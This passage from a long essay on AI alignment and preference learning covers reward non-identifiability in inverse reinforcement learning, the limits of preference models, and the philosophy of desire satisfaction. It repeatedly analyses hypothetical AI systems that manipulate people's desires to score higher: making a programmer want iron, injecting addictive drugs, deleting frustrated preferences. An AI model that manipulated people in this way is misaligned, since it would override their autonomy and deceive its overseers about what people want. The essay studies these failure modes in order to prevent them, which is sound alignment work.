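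Sen also objected to using one ranking for too many purposes. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes a passage in which he points out that economists expect the same ranking to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, summarise her view of what should be done and describe what she does. A person with no use for these distinctions, he writes, "must be a bit of a fool". A preference model likewise gives each answer one score. This does little harm if the score is used only to predict what raters will choose. It becomes a problem when a developer treats the score as a measure of what people want and trains another system to increase it.

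### Telling a mistake from a desire

A man walks past a bakery. If he dislikes bread, a helpful machine should leave him alone. If he wants bread but wrongly believes the shop is closed, the machine should tell him it is open. The machine can't tell whether he made a mistake unless it knows what he wanted, and its evidence for what he wanted is what he did.

The difficulty arises even for a person who never makes mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, began with Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and found that many reward functions usually fit it. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the simplest case, a reward function that is zero everywhere. Under this function every action is equally good, so it fits whatever the man does, including walking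 past the bakery. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This excludes the zero function, but for a reason that comes from the researchers rather than from the man's behaviour.

People do make mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this makes the problem much worse. They divide the explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which says how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into actions. The planner contains all of the person's good sense, biases and confusion. The machine sees only the result, and many combinations of planner and reward function produce the same result. The man at the bakery could be fully rational, fully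 anti-rational or indifferent:

| Explanation | Value of walking past | Value of going in | How he chooses | What a machine serving these values would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | He takes the action with the highest value | Help him to walk past |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | He takes the action with the lowest value | Get him into the shop |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | He walks past whatever the values are | Nothing in particular |

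All of these explanations predict that he walks past. Watching him for longer doesn't help. If he goes in the next day, the rational explanation assigns a reward of 1 to going in on that day, the anti-rational one assigns −1, and the indifferent one adds going in to the list of things he does regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what the man would do in every possible situation. It still can't tell what he values, because any reward function fits his behaviour if it is combined with a suitable planner.

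They connect this result with Hume's argument that facts about what is don't imply any conclusion about what ought to be. The man's behavior is a fact about what is, while his reward function specifies what ought to happen by his own standards.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This rule, known as Occam's razor, might seem to eliminate the anti-rational explanation, which looks absurdly contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether it does by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

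Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the man would ever do is a million bits long. Any explanation that fits his behaviour must contain about that much information, because running its planner on its reward function reproduces the behaviour. The indifferent explanation is barely longer, since it consists of the million-bit program, a short instruction to ignore the reward function, and a reward function of zero. The rational explanation adds to the program a short instruction that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the program would do and 0 to everything else, and the anti-rational explanation adds a minus sign to this. So all three explanations are close to the minimum length.

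A believable explanation is probably longer, because it has to include where the man goes wrong and by how much, and his behaviour doesn't determine this. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A believable explanation of their offers would have to include how much of each offer was due to this bias, and why the bias was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Suppose these details add 1,000 bits. A standard way to favour simplicity is to halve an explanation's probability for every extra bit, which would make the believable explanation 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less probable than the indifferent one.

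"He likes bread" is a very compact explanation of a thousand visits to bakeries, but the shortest program for his behaviour can use the same shortcut, and the indifferent explanation can then include that whole program. Anything that shortens the believable explanation in this way also shortens its rivals.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the believable explanation is longer. They argue that human biases involve a lot of detail, that people disagree about what is rational, and that attempts to find a simple rule have a long history of failure. They also concede that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is the single symbol "0", although the designer would need to know the right explanation first.

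They do prove, for any reasonable language, that each explanation has a mirror image of similar length, made by reversing both the reward function and the planner. "He likes bread and chooses fairly sensibly" becomes "he dislikes bread and chooses fairly perversely". If describing the reversal takes ten extra bits, the mirror image starts out about 1,000 times less probable, and a machine could reasonably neglect it. But no evidence will change that ratio, because, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, two theories with identical predictions keep the same relative probability whatever anyone observes. This is harmless for prediction, since either theory will do, but it matters for a machine that has to decide whether to offer the man bread.

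### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine can learn people's desires only if it has what they call normative assumptions, such as assumptions about which desires are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. It can't get these from observation alone. People judge each other's desires every day and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

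One way to supply them is to describe human errors explicitly. Suppose Ben plans on Monday to have a salad for Friday's lunch, but on Friday he buys a doughnut. Psychologists have found that people often discount delayed benefits hyperbolically. One hyperbolic formula divides a benefit's value by 1 plus the number of days until it arrives. Suppose the doughnut is worth 6 at lunch and the salad is worth 10 a day later, when Ben feels better for it. On Friday the doughnut counts as 6 and the salad as 10 / 2 = 5, so he buys the doughnut. On Monday, four days earlier, the doughnut counts as 6 / 5 = 1.2 and the salad as 10 / 6, or about 1.7, so he plans to have the salad. A machine that uses this formula can explain both choices with one set of values, in which the salad is worth more.

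Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey work of this kind, including models of people's attitudes to risk. They report an empirical study by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward function, and a more accurate model reduced them. To measure such errors, though, a researcher must already know the right reward function. Skalse and Abate think no model of human behaviour will ever be entirely accurate, so the important question for them is whether a small error in the model causes a small or large error in the inferred desires.

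The formula predicts Ben's choices on both days, but even a more accurate one wouldn't show that Monday's choice is what he really wants and Friday's is a lapse. He might think he is too strict with himself on Mondays. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* rejects the idea that people's choices vary with context because of errors in their reasoning, and questions whether any of the conflicting choices is the correct one. Someone who counts the doughnut as a mistake is making a judgement about Ben's desires that isn't in the discounting formula.

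Another approach is to infer beliefs and desires together. Suppose the man at the bakery has a 50% chance of wanting bread and, independently, a 50% chance of believing the shop is open, and that he goes in exactly when he wants bread and believes the shop is open. He walks past in three of the four equally likely cases, and in one of those three he wants bread, so the probability that he wants it is still 1/3. If a passer-by then tells him that the shop is open and he turns back, he almost certainly wants bread. A machine can therefore separate desires from beliefs by watching what happens when the beliefs change. This works because the calculation assumes that he acts sensibly on what he believes and wants. On the anti-rational explanation, his turning back would show that he dislikes bread.

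A machine might avoid that assumption by learning how people make decisions from examples labelled with what they want. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model of behaviour and the reward function in separate steps and ran into serious practical difficulties. Even if the method worked, someone would still have to say what the people in the examples wanted.

The machine could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely hand can beat, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She bets instead of folding. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, infer from his confidence that he has the better hand, and want to flatter him by letting him win. The two reward functions are exact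 opposites here, yet both explain her bet. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But this would work only if the program's labels, such as "probability of winning", meant what they appear to mean. A human brain has no labels, so the observer would first have to work out what its activity represents.

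The most obvious solution is to ask people what they want. Sen thought that economists presumed too little when they ignored sources of information other than choice, and the man at the bakery can say that he wanted bread but mistakenly thought the shop was closed. His words are also behaviour, and an anti-rational planner could produce them too. But the assumption that people usually mean what they say about their desires is modest, and combined with his statement it excludes all three explanations in the table.

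Reports are still an imperfect guide. People don't know all their own biases, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of survey questions changed what people said about their values. They also describe a study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about which choice was rational in a puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A machine that relies on reports therefore has to decide when and how to ask, and which answer to keep if a person gives conflicting ones.

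Large language models may make this easier, because they learn from an enormous amount of writing in which people discuss each other's motives. If a prompt describes a man who looks longingly at a bakery window, reads a "Closed" sign and walks on, a language model will probably continue that he wanted bread. Nobody has to write down the rule that connects longing looks with desires, because the model has learned it from human writing. This gives a machine an easy way to acquire the normative assumptions that people share. It is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which concerns behaviour without such assumptions. But the machine will also acquire people's prejudices about each other, and where people disagree, there is no single set of assumptions to acquire. For example, a study by Miller, which Armstrong and Mindermann cite, found that Americans and Indians explained the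 same behaviour in systematically different ways.

### How much comparisons can identify

Researchers have recently studied how much a developer can infer about people's desires from their choices, given an assumption about how desires lead to choices. The answer depends a good deal on the assumption.

Random error in a person's choices can help show how strongly she prefers one option to another. If she always chose the better of two options, her choices would show which one she preferred, but not by how much. If she chooses the worse option more often when the two are close in value, the frequency of her errors shows how close they are. Even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward function, but Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) offer a solution in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* for a class of problems in which behaviour is partly random.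 Bradley-Terry scores depend on the same idea. The formula converts the 73 per cent into a gap of 1 point only by assuming a particular relation between value and error.

Comparisons also have to link the items they rank. *ResponseRank* (2025) summarises the classical result for a fixed list of items: if the comparisons link the items closely enough, the choices determine the Bradley-Terry scores, up to a constant added to all of them. If raters compare soups only with soups and films only with films, no amount of data shows whether they would rather have a good soup or a good film. A neural network will still score both, but the difference between those scores will come from how the network generalises. *ResponseRank* adds information about the strength of each preference, which may help when data are scarce, but it has the same two limits.

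A 73 per cent choice rate can also arise in different ways. Every rater might be a little unsure, or 73 of 100 might firmly prefer A and the other 27 firmly prefer B. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tries to capture such differences by giving each answer a spread as well as an average value. The paper proves that comparisons alone can't determine both. If two answers differ by 1 on average and each has a spread of 1, raters choose the better one about 76 per cent of the time, and doubling the difference and both spreads leaves that rate unchanged.

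The paper's solution is to have raters also judge each answer on its own, saying whether it is acceptable (its value is above 0) and whether it is good (its value is above 1). If 84 per cent find it acceptable and 50 per cent find it good, its average value is 1 and its spread is 1. If 69 per cent find it acceptable and 50 per cent find it good, the average is still 1 but the spread is 2. The proof assumes that values follow a bell curve, and a simulation in the paper recovers both the average and the spread. With real raters, the result also depends on them using "acceptable" and "good" in the same way.

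A wrong assumption about what raters are comparing can do more damage. Suppose they watch two clips of a delivery robot. In one it starts on a busy street, wastes most of its chances and delivers five parcels. In the other it starts on a quiet street, does everything right and delivers three. A rater who goes by the total will choose the first clip, and a rater who goes by the quality of the robot's decisions will choose the second. If the developer assumes that raters go by the total, they will take a preference for the second clip as evidence that delivering parcels is bad. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compares these two assumptions, which researchers call the partial return model and the regret model. It proposes changing how people express their preferences so that their choices fit the developer's model. This makes the assumption more accurate,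 and it may be a sensible way to collect data for a narrow task. But the developer then decides in advance what a choice will mean, and an observer of ordinary behaviour can't do that.

A developer could also accept that several reward functions fit the data and look for a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes an approach of this general kind, and describes partial identifiability as the main obstacle to using reward learning more widely. The approach is useful if the remaining reward functions are similar, but it does little for a machine that can't rule out either the rational or the anti-rational explanation of the man at the bakery. Whichever action the machine brings about, it loses 1 point under one of the explanations, and the best it can do is toss a coin and lose half a point on average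 under either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that if a machine can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, there is one under which it falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

### What a preference model has to assume

A preference model avoids the circularity that Sen found in revealed preference. Developers fit its scores to some choices and use them to predict others, so the predictions can be wrong. They can check by holding back part of their data. If the scores imply that 88 per cent of raters will choose A over C and only half do, the model has failed, regardless of how preference is defined.

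The same check can't separate desires from mistakes, because a mistake that raters make regularly is as easy to predict as a desire. Suppose 73 per cent of raters choose a fluent medical answer over a clumsy one, and the fluent answer contains an error that most of them miss. The model scores the fluent answer 1 point higher and correctly predicts what the next group of raters will choose. The formula treats errors as random slips that become rarer as the gap in value grows, so it can't represent an error that most people make in the same direction. It also assumes that raters are expressing their desires rather than their idea of what a good answer should look like.

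The developer could give raters an hour to look up the facts. If only 30 per cent then choose the fluent answer, the gap changes from 1 point in its favour to about 0.85 against it. Both figures accurately summarise what people chose. A developer who uses the second assumes that the raters wanted a correct answer more than a fluent one. Most of them would surely agree if she asked, but her view of their desires didn't come from the comparisons.

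## Aiming at satisfied desires or at the things desired

Suppose a machine knows that Ana wants roses in her garden. It could plant roses, or it could leave the nettles already growing there and get Ana to want those instead. Either way, she ends up with what she wants. Which plan is right depends on how the machine's designers defined its goal. More evidence about Ana won't settle the question, because the machine already knows what she wants.

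One objection to the goal of fulfilling human desires is that it can favour the nettles. The argument has four premises:

1. Satisfaction is a relation between a desire and a state of the world.
2. A machine whose final goal is that desires be satisfied aims at this relation.
3. The machine can bring the relation about from either side, by changing the world to suit the desire or by changing the desire to suit the world.
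4. Changing the desire will sometimes be cheaper or more certain, or will make more satisfaction possible.

The machine will therefore sometimes make people want something as well as provide it. Its goal contains an influence incentive, meaning that changing people's desires is part of the best way to achieve that goal.

The first premise follows from the definition of satisfaction. The third and fourth are plausible for any machine that can influence people, since parents and advertisers change people's desires all the time, and nettles grow without help. Designers can avoid the remaining premise, the second, by choosing a different goal. Assistance games avoid the argument because θ, the parameter for what the human cares about, never changes during the game, which rules out half of the third premise.

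In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke finds the same two routes in preference utilitarianism, the view that an action is morally good if it leads to the greatest overall satisfaction of preferences. If Ann has a banana but would prefer an apple, someone could give her an apple or make her prefer the banana. If Ben is starving, someone could give him food or make him want to die. The theory counts only the amount of satisfaction, so in itself it is neutral between the two routes, although people usually assume that it recommends the apple and the food.

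### A programmer who wants X

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, imagines a programmer who tries to give an AI the principle "Do what I want". She comes close to succeeding, but the AI ends up with a utility function that scores her desires and the world together:

| | 20 units of X exist | 30 units of Y exist |
|---|---|---|
| She weakly wants X | 20 | 0 |
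| She strongly wants Y | 0 | 60 |

These figures give the AI 1 point for each unit of something she weakly wants and 2 points for each unit of something she strongly wants. She starts in the top row, and X is hard to obtain. If the AI gets her 20 units of X, it scores 20. If it makes Y while she still wants X, it scores nothing. But if it makes her strongly want Y and then makes 30 units of Y, it scores 60. Yudkowsky suggests that Y might be iron atoms, which are very stable. Since more iron always means more points, he concludes that the AI would destroy the world.

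He considers and rejects three fixes. One is to put a limit on the utility function, or to make the AI ignore how strongly the programmer wants things. Suppose every satisfied desire now scores 1. If the AI has a 90 per cent chance of obtaining X, trying to get it is worth 0.9. If it has a 99 per cent chance of making her want iron that is already there, doing so is worth 0.99. The AI still replaces her desire, because it is more likely to satisfy the new one.

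Another patch is to forbid the AI to modify the programmer. Yudkowsky objects that it then couldn't talk to her, since talking to people modifies them. A milder rule might let it change her beliefs but not her desires. The two are hard to separate, though, since someone who learns how a factory makes its sausages may stop wanting one. In the comments below his essay, Yudkowsky said that he approved of changes that come from learning facts. When a commenter replied that Yudkowsky would surely distrust an AI that persuaded him using only new facts, Yudkowsky agreed that there were AIs he wouldn't trust to tell him true facts. An AI that can choose which of thousands of true facts to tell someone has a good deal of control over what that person comes to want.

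The remaining fix is to forbid particular ways of modifying her, such as drugs or brain surgery. This doesn't change the AI's goal, so the AI still scores higher by changing her desires and has an incentive to find a method that isn't on the list. Like the instructions to the household robot that cooked the cat, the list would have gaps, and a very capable machine would be searching for them.

### Two calculators

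Yudkowsky illustrates the AI's mistake with two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the first is meant to answer "What is 2 + 3?" Only 5 is right, so the calculator can get it wrong. The second is meant to answer "What does this calculator output when someone presses 2, + and 3?" Any number it shows is right, whether 5 or 17.

He thinks people are like the calculator that does arithmetic. They ask what will keep their friends from getting hurt, which they can get wrong, rather than "What will I decide to do?", which any decision would answer correctly. The programmer's AI is like the self-predicting calculator, because it can change what she asks for to fit its answer.

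The comparison isn't exact. Nothing determines which number the self-predicting calculator should show, so its question is viciously circular. The AI with the table has a definite ranking, in which 60 beats 20, so its goal is well defined. Its circularity is causal, because her desire affects what the AI does and what the AI does affects her desire. The goal becomes empty only in the special case where every satisfied desire scores the same and every desire is equally easy to create and satisfy. The AI could then meet its goal equally well by creating any desire, as long as it also provided the thing desired.

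Yudkowsky also explains why a designer might make this mistake. In his example, the arithmetic calculator wants to build an AI to answer its question, but it can't write the question down because it can't read its own circuits. It has to tell the AI to find the question in those circuits and answer it. The calculator might be tempted to reward the AI whenever the calculator asks something and gets the matching answer, but the AI could then earn its reward by rewiring the calculator to ask something easy. The designer needs a way to point at the question already in the circuits, and Yudkowsky says he was still working on parts of this problem.

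### What fixes the question

Yudkowsky wrote the essay in reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had summarised Yudkowsky's view as "'I should X' means that I would attempt to X were I fully informed." Yudkowsky rejected this summary because it makes the right action depend on what a person would try to do, as with the self-predicting calculator. In his view, "I should do X" means that X answers a fixed question, which begins "What will save my people? How can we all have more fun?" and continues with perhaps a thousand other concerns.

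Ord then asked where a person's question comes from. If it comes from what she would want after hearing all the best arguments, his summary seems to have been right after all. He also asked whether, if her preferences change later, she meant something different by "should" before, or was wrong at one of the two times.

Yudkowsky replied that Ord might be asking what caused a person's question, how an AI could learn it, or what justified it. He said that evolution and the history of ideas caused the question, that an AI could learn it by examining the person's brain, and that the person could justify it only by appealing to the question itself.

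Ord pressed Yudkowsky with the example of Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everyone's if she heard certain arguments. When she asks what she should do, is her question about her own pleasure or everyone's? Yudkowsky answered that her question includes both her present concern and her responsiveness to the arguments, and that "should" refers to what they would lead her to value. A drug with the same effect would be different, he said, because a drug is not an argument and Mary could reject the change on moral grounds. Ord also asked about a case in which Mary would approve today of the values she will have in one year, and in one year would approve of those she will have in two, but would disapprove today of the values she will have in two years. "That's progress", Yudkowsky answered, adding that the ancient Greeks might be horrified by parts of modern civilisation.

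The fixed question consists of a starting point and a way of developing from it, so it is less like 2 + 3 than the calculator analogy implies. Yudkowsky conceded that Mary might end up with different values if she heard the arguments in a different order, and that any choice of order could be challenged on moral grounds. But he insisted that the definition must start from her current values. If her developed values were defined only in terms of themselves, the calculation would either never end or allow any result, as happened with the factorial when its first line was missing. Ord's questions show that the starting point may not lead to a single answer, but they don't undermine Yudkowsky's main requirement that the AI must not choose the starting point.

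### The satisfaction reading and the object reading

Philosophers had already drawn a similar distinction in a debate about what preference utilitarians should value. In *Value Based on Preferences*, a dialogue between Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996), Österberg argues that what has value in itself is the satisfaction of people's desires (the satisfaction reading), while Rabinowicz argues that it is the things people desire (the object reading).

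Rabinowicz's *Värde grundat på preferens* (1996), a shorter Swedish version of his side of the argument, uses the example of people who want the rainforest to survive for its own sake. Their desire is satisfied if and only if the forest survives. It still matters which of these has the value, because this match depends on what people happen to desire. If they came to want car parks instead, satisfying their desire would require car parks, and the forest's survival would satisfy nobody.

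*On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value* (Van Weelden, 2018) discusses the same distinction in theories of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Van Weelden calls the satisfaction reading the "combo view" because it assigns value to the combination of a desire and its object. Suppose Evangeline wants to meet the actor William Shatner. She cares about meeting him, but she may be indifferent to the combination of wanting to meet him and meeting him. Van Weelden argues that a theory which makes a person's good depend on what she cares about should therefore assign value to the meeting itself.

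Rabinowicz draws a further argument against the satisfaction reading from Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop and philosopher. Butler criticised the idea that people pursue only their own happiness. He argued that self-love needs other desires, such as hunger or ambition, and that without them it would have "absolutely nothing to employ itself about". Similarly, if people's only preference were that their preferences be satisfied, they would have no preferences to satisfy. Rabinowicz objects that, on the satisfaction reading, nothing people ordinarily pursue has value, yet the reading depends on their continuing to pursue it.

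This is a serious problem for a person who adopts the satisfaction reading as her whole outlook on life, but less so for a machine. A good host may want only that her guests get what they want, and this goal has content as long as the guests want things like food or conversation. Butler's argument shows that a machine with this goal needs people who desire something other than the satisfaction of desires. But while Butler's self-love had to rely on the other desires a person already had, the machine might be able to create the desires it satisfies.

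### The drug and the red tree

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a case that shows what is wrong with manufacturing desires. Heathwood (2019) quotes it in full in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*. Someone offers to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake each morning with a very strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it will become extremely painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You will have ample supplies of the drug, so you can always avoid this pain. The injections and their after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your life will go on as before.

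If a person's life goes better the more satisfied desire it contains in total, the drug is a great benefit. A desire of strength 10, satisfied every morning for a year, adds 3,650 points to the total. Parfit finds this conclusion implausible, and few people would accept the offer, but a machine that maximized that total would inject everybody.

Some of the resistance to Parfit's drug may come from the threat of pain, or from dislike of depending on a supplier. Christoph Fehige's example in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, in the collection *Preferences* (1998), involves neither. Someone paints the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Her new desire is satisfied, but Fehige thinks this does her no good. He concludes that having an extra desire and satisfying it is no better for a person than not having the desire.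 In his view, preferences matter because frustrating them is bad.

Kate's case is convincing partly because she gets nothing else out of the tree. If her aunt taught her to love music and then took her to concerts, most people would say the aunt had done her some good. Fehige could answer that the good lies in Kate's enjoyment, which she wanted anyway. If so, the example doesn't count against him, and it doesn't justify a machine that counts satisfied desires whether or not anyone enjoys them.

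### Counting only global preferences

Parfit suggested that a desire theory should count global preferences, which concern a whole life or a part of one considered as a whole. People can prefer a life that contains less satisfied desire in total. Before the injection, most would prefer a life without the addiction, so an AI that counted their global preferences then would not inject them. Russell's test with the two films also draws on global preferences, since a viewer judges a whole life and can reject one with thousands of injections even if each craving is promptly met.

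The weakness of this reply is that a machine might change the global preference too. It could first make someone prefer a life of daily injections and then provide it. Zinke describes this manoeuvre for preferences about preferences. In Zinke's example, a teenager, Ann, wants to be a pop star and also wants nobody to change that ambition. Someone who changed only the ambition would frustrate her second wish. But they could change the second wish first, and then Ann would no longer mind losing the ambition. If she has further wishes about her wishes, they can start with the highest-order one or change them all at once.

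This works only if a wish stops counting once the person no longer has it. On Monday Ann wanted her ambition to remain unchanged on Tuesday, and it didn't. If that wish still counts on Tuesday, changing her mind first doesn't avoid frustrating it. Zinke also mentions a preference that nobody can get around this way, which is that there be no interference with any of one's preferences, including this one. But if a machine adds up satisfaction, enough new satisfaction could still outweigh violating that preference.

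Global preferences also have a drawback as a measure of welfare. Heathwood imagines someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto herself to save five strangers. She gets the outcome she most prefers, so a theory that counts her preference about her life as a whole seems to imply that dying was best for her. This is absurd, since her act was a sacrifice. The problem is smaller for Russell's machine, which is supposed to serve unselfish preferences as well as selfish ones. But a machine that used global preferences to measure what people had given up for others would count willing heroes as having given up nothing.

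Heathwood prefers to count only desires in which a person is genuinely attracted to something, not those in which she is merely disposed to try to get it. He cites Warren Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees. This disposition seems to give the man no reason to turn the radios on. If Parfit's addict wants her injections only in this way, satisfying her desire does her no good. An AI that counted only genuine attraction would then gain nothing from creating Parfit's addiction. It could still gain by creating an addiction that involved genuine attraction, or by making the programmer fall in love with iron.

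### Counting only frustration

If satisfied desires score 0 and frustrated ones score minus their strength, the AI gains nothing by creating desires. A person would score 0 whether she had no craving for the drug or had a craving and a perfectly reliable supply, so the AI would have no reason to inject her. If the supply had a 1 per cent chance of failing each morning, a craving with a strength of 10 would lower her score by an average of 0.1 points a day, and the AI would have a reason not to inject her.

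If only frustrated desires count, the AI in Yudkowsky's example gains nothing by making the programmer want something more strongly. But she still wants X, which is hard to obtain, and the AI can reach a perfect score of 0 by making her stop wanting it. Zinke imagines a "preference adjustment machine" that first deletes every preference the world doesn't satisfy, then creates the strongest possible preferences for whatever is already the case, including the day of the week on which the last dinosaur died. Counting only frustration makes the second step pointless, but the AI has as much reason as before to carry out the first.

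The rule ultimately favours having no desires at all. A person with a thousand satisfied desires and one frustrated desire scores worse than a person with none, and a flourishing world in which someone stubs a toe scores worse than an empty one. A defender can reply that people want to stay alive and to keep most of their desires, so killing them or wiping their minds would badly frustrate those desires. This is a good reply if their earlier desires still count after the AI has removed them, but it doesn't cover people who haven't been born. Each new person will have some frustrated desires, and under this rule nothing in her life can make up for them. The AI would therefore have reason to prevent births except where existing people wanted children strongly enough.

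### Aiming at what people already want

On the object reading, the AI would aim at X itself, because the programmer wants X. Whether this solves the problem depends on whose desires pick out the objects, and when. Van Weelden allows that his two views may agree completely about how well off any person is. If Evangeline's new desires would make new things good for her, an addicted Evangeline gets something good every morning on the object reading as well, and an AI that maximised the total would still inject her.

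To prevent this, the object reading has to let people's actual desires determine what is valuable even in situations where they would want something else. Rabinowicz adopts this version. If people now want the rainforest to survive even in a future where nobody cares about it, its survival would be valuable in that future. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) compare this with a familiar account of colour, on which green things are those that look a certain way to people as they actually are. If a pill made grass look red to everyone, the grass would still be green on this account. Likewise, making people indifferent to the forest wouldn't make it worthless.

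For an AI, the actual desires would be those that people had before it acted. In Yudkowsky's example, 20 units of X would then score 20 and 30 units of Y would score 0, whatever the programmer came to want. In the drug case, future injections would have no value, because she doesn't want them now. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay proposed something similar. One suggested measuring how utility changes with the quantity of X while holding the desire constant. Another suggested defining human values by what happened before the AI started running, and complained that Yudkowsky had overlooked this obvious patch. The second commenter's patch solves the problem shown in the table, because it gives the AI a dated goal, like "what Ana wanted at noon on Monday", and so removes the reward for changing the programmer's desire. None of Yudkowsky's three patches did that, though his "fixed question"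 has a similar purpose.

The drawback, as with Ana's soup and fish, is that people change their minds for good reasons. Two cases from the comments support opposite conclusions about whether an AI should keep to people's earlier desires. In one, an outside power reprograms everyone to enjoy murder, and an AI that kept to their earlier desires would still try to prevent murder. In the other, a time traveller from 1800 refuses to listen to modern arguments against slavery. An AI that took its goal from the desires of slaveholders in 1800 might be just as hard to persuade.

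Rabinowicz's version can deal with some changes of mind, because people's desires may include conditions. Ana may want the rainforest to survive even if she stops caring about it, but want soup on Friday only if she still feels like soup. An AI that respected the condition would let her have fish. But this also gives the AI an incentive to influence her desires again. If she wants to eat whatever she feels like on Friday, the AI could satisfy that desire by making her feel like toast. To rule this out, the AI would need to know which influences on her appetite she accepts. She might welcome the smell of baking, object to a pill, and have no opinion about an advertisement.

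The object reading also changes the AI's purpose. McNaughton and Garrard argue that this reading isn't a form of utilitarianism, because it allows a world to be valuable even if nobody in it has any preferences to satisfy. As van Roojen (1996) points out, the satisfaction reading recommends giving people in a changed situation what they want there, while Rabinowicz's version recommends what people actually want now. An AI that followed Rabinowicz's version would give future generations what the present generation wants, except where people now want their descendants to have their own way. Designers could instead have the AI count each new person's desires when she is born, but then it might score higher by influencing who is born and what they grow up to want.

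### People who change their own desires

Yudkowsky's diagnosis of the AI's mistake rests on his claim that we don't judge a future good just because, in that future, our brains want something and that thing exists. If we did, he says, we would be happy for someone to modify us to want something easy to provide. One commenter doubted this, noting that people who study ascetic philosophies are trying to want less, and that many people would take a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another wrote that he wouldn't mind being "blissed out by iron atoms".

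A commenter in the same discussion replied that ascetics change only what they want as a means and keep their final goals, but admitted that this would be hard to test. The claim fits the juice drinker, who wants to be healthy and enjoy her drink, since the pill helps with both. It is less convincing for a convert who gives up an ambition she had pursued for its own sake.

But Yudkowsky's premise is only that a match between desire and world isn't enough to make a future good. People can welcome easier desires and still accept this, as ascetics do. Someone who gives up wine for a calm mind would be horrified to be given an overwhelming desire for gravel and a large heap of it, because she cares which desires she ends up with and how she comes to have them. The man who would enjoy his iron atoms is a better counterexample, if he means it, though he may be attracted by the bliss. The objection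 does count against any rule that forbids an AI to help people change their desires, since the ascetic would want its help.

Zinke gives other cases in which changing a desire seems right. The teenage Ann wants to be a pop star, but she has a terrible voice and will never be one, so her parents might interest her in painting or sport. Later she wants to spend her honeymoon in the mountains, while Ben wants to go to the sea, and they can't afford both. Zinke tries out a rule for such cases: satisfy people's actual preferences first, and change them only if that is impossible. The rule forbids Parfit's injections, and it allows the switch to iron only if X is impossible to get, not merely difficult. But if there is wine in the house, the rule wrongly favours giving it to the ascetic over removing her desire for it, unless her wish to stop wanting it takes priority.

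Zinke's deeper worry is that a preference utilitarian has no reason to adopt any such rule. The rule's appeal seems to come from the value of autonomy, or of being the author of one's own preferences, but a preference utilitarian values only satisfaction. An AI whose sole aim is satisfied desires has no reason to adopt the rule either, so designers who add it are giving the AI a second aim. They could try to derive that aim from people's own desires, since most people care about what they come to want. The philosopher Voorhoeve thinks that having the preferences one wants to have is central to human life. He proposes judging a person's welfare by her "extended preferences", which rank combinations of circumstances and preferences. Ana could then rank roses with a love of roses above nettles with a love of nettles. But Voorhoeve finds that this creates great difficulties, because extended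 preferences can change too.

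## When the system can change the desires that set its goal

As with Yudkowsky's programmer, a machine gains nothing by changing Ana's desires if its goal depends only on the ones she had before it acted. But a machine usually learns about people while it is acting, and its actions can affect the answers it gets. It can also change people while giving them exactly what they first wanted.

### Learning a goal while acting on it

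*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses machines that learn a reward function and pursue it at the same time. Its example is a child who asks only one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, then adopts the reward function that parent names. Banking is the easier career, so the child will get a reward of 10 under the banker function and only 1 under the doctor function. Whether the child learns anything by asking depends on the parents.

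Suppose that the parents agree with each other, but the child doesn't know which career they favour. Asking either of them reveals a fact that was there already. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable. Let μ be an environment, meaning a complete account of how the world would respond to anything the machine might do, and let h be the history of what the machine has done and observed. A learning process is uninfluenceable if its probability for each reward function R has the form

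P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The machine's actions affect how much it finds out about μ, but they don't affect which reward function goes with each μ.

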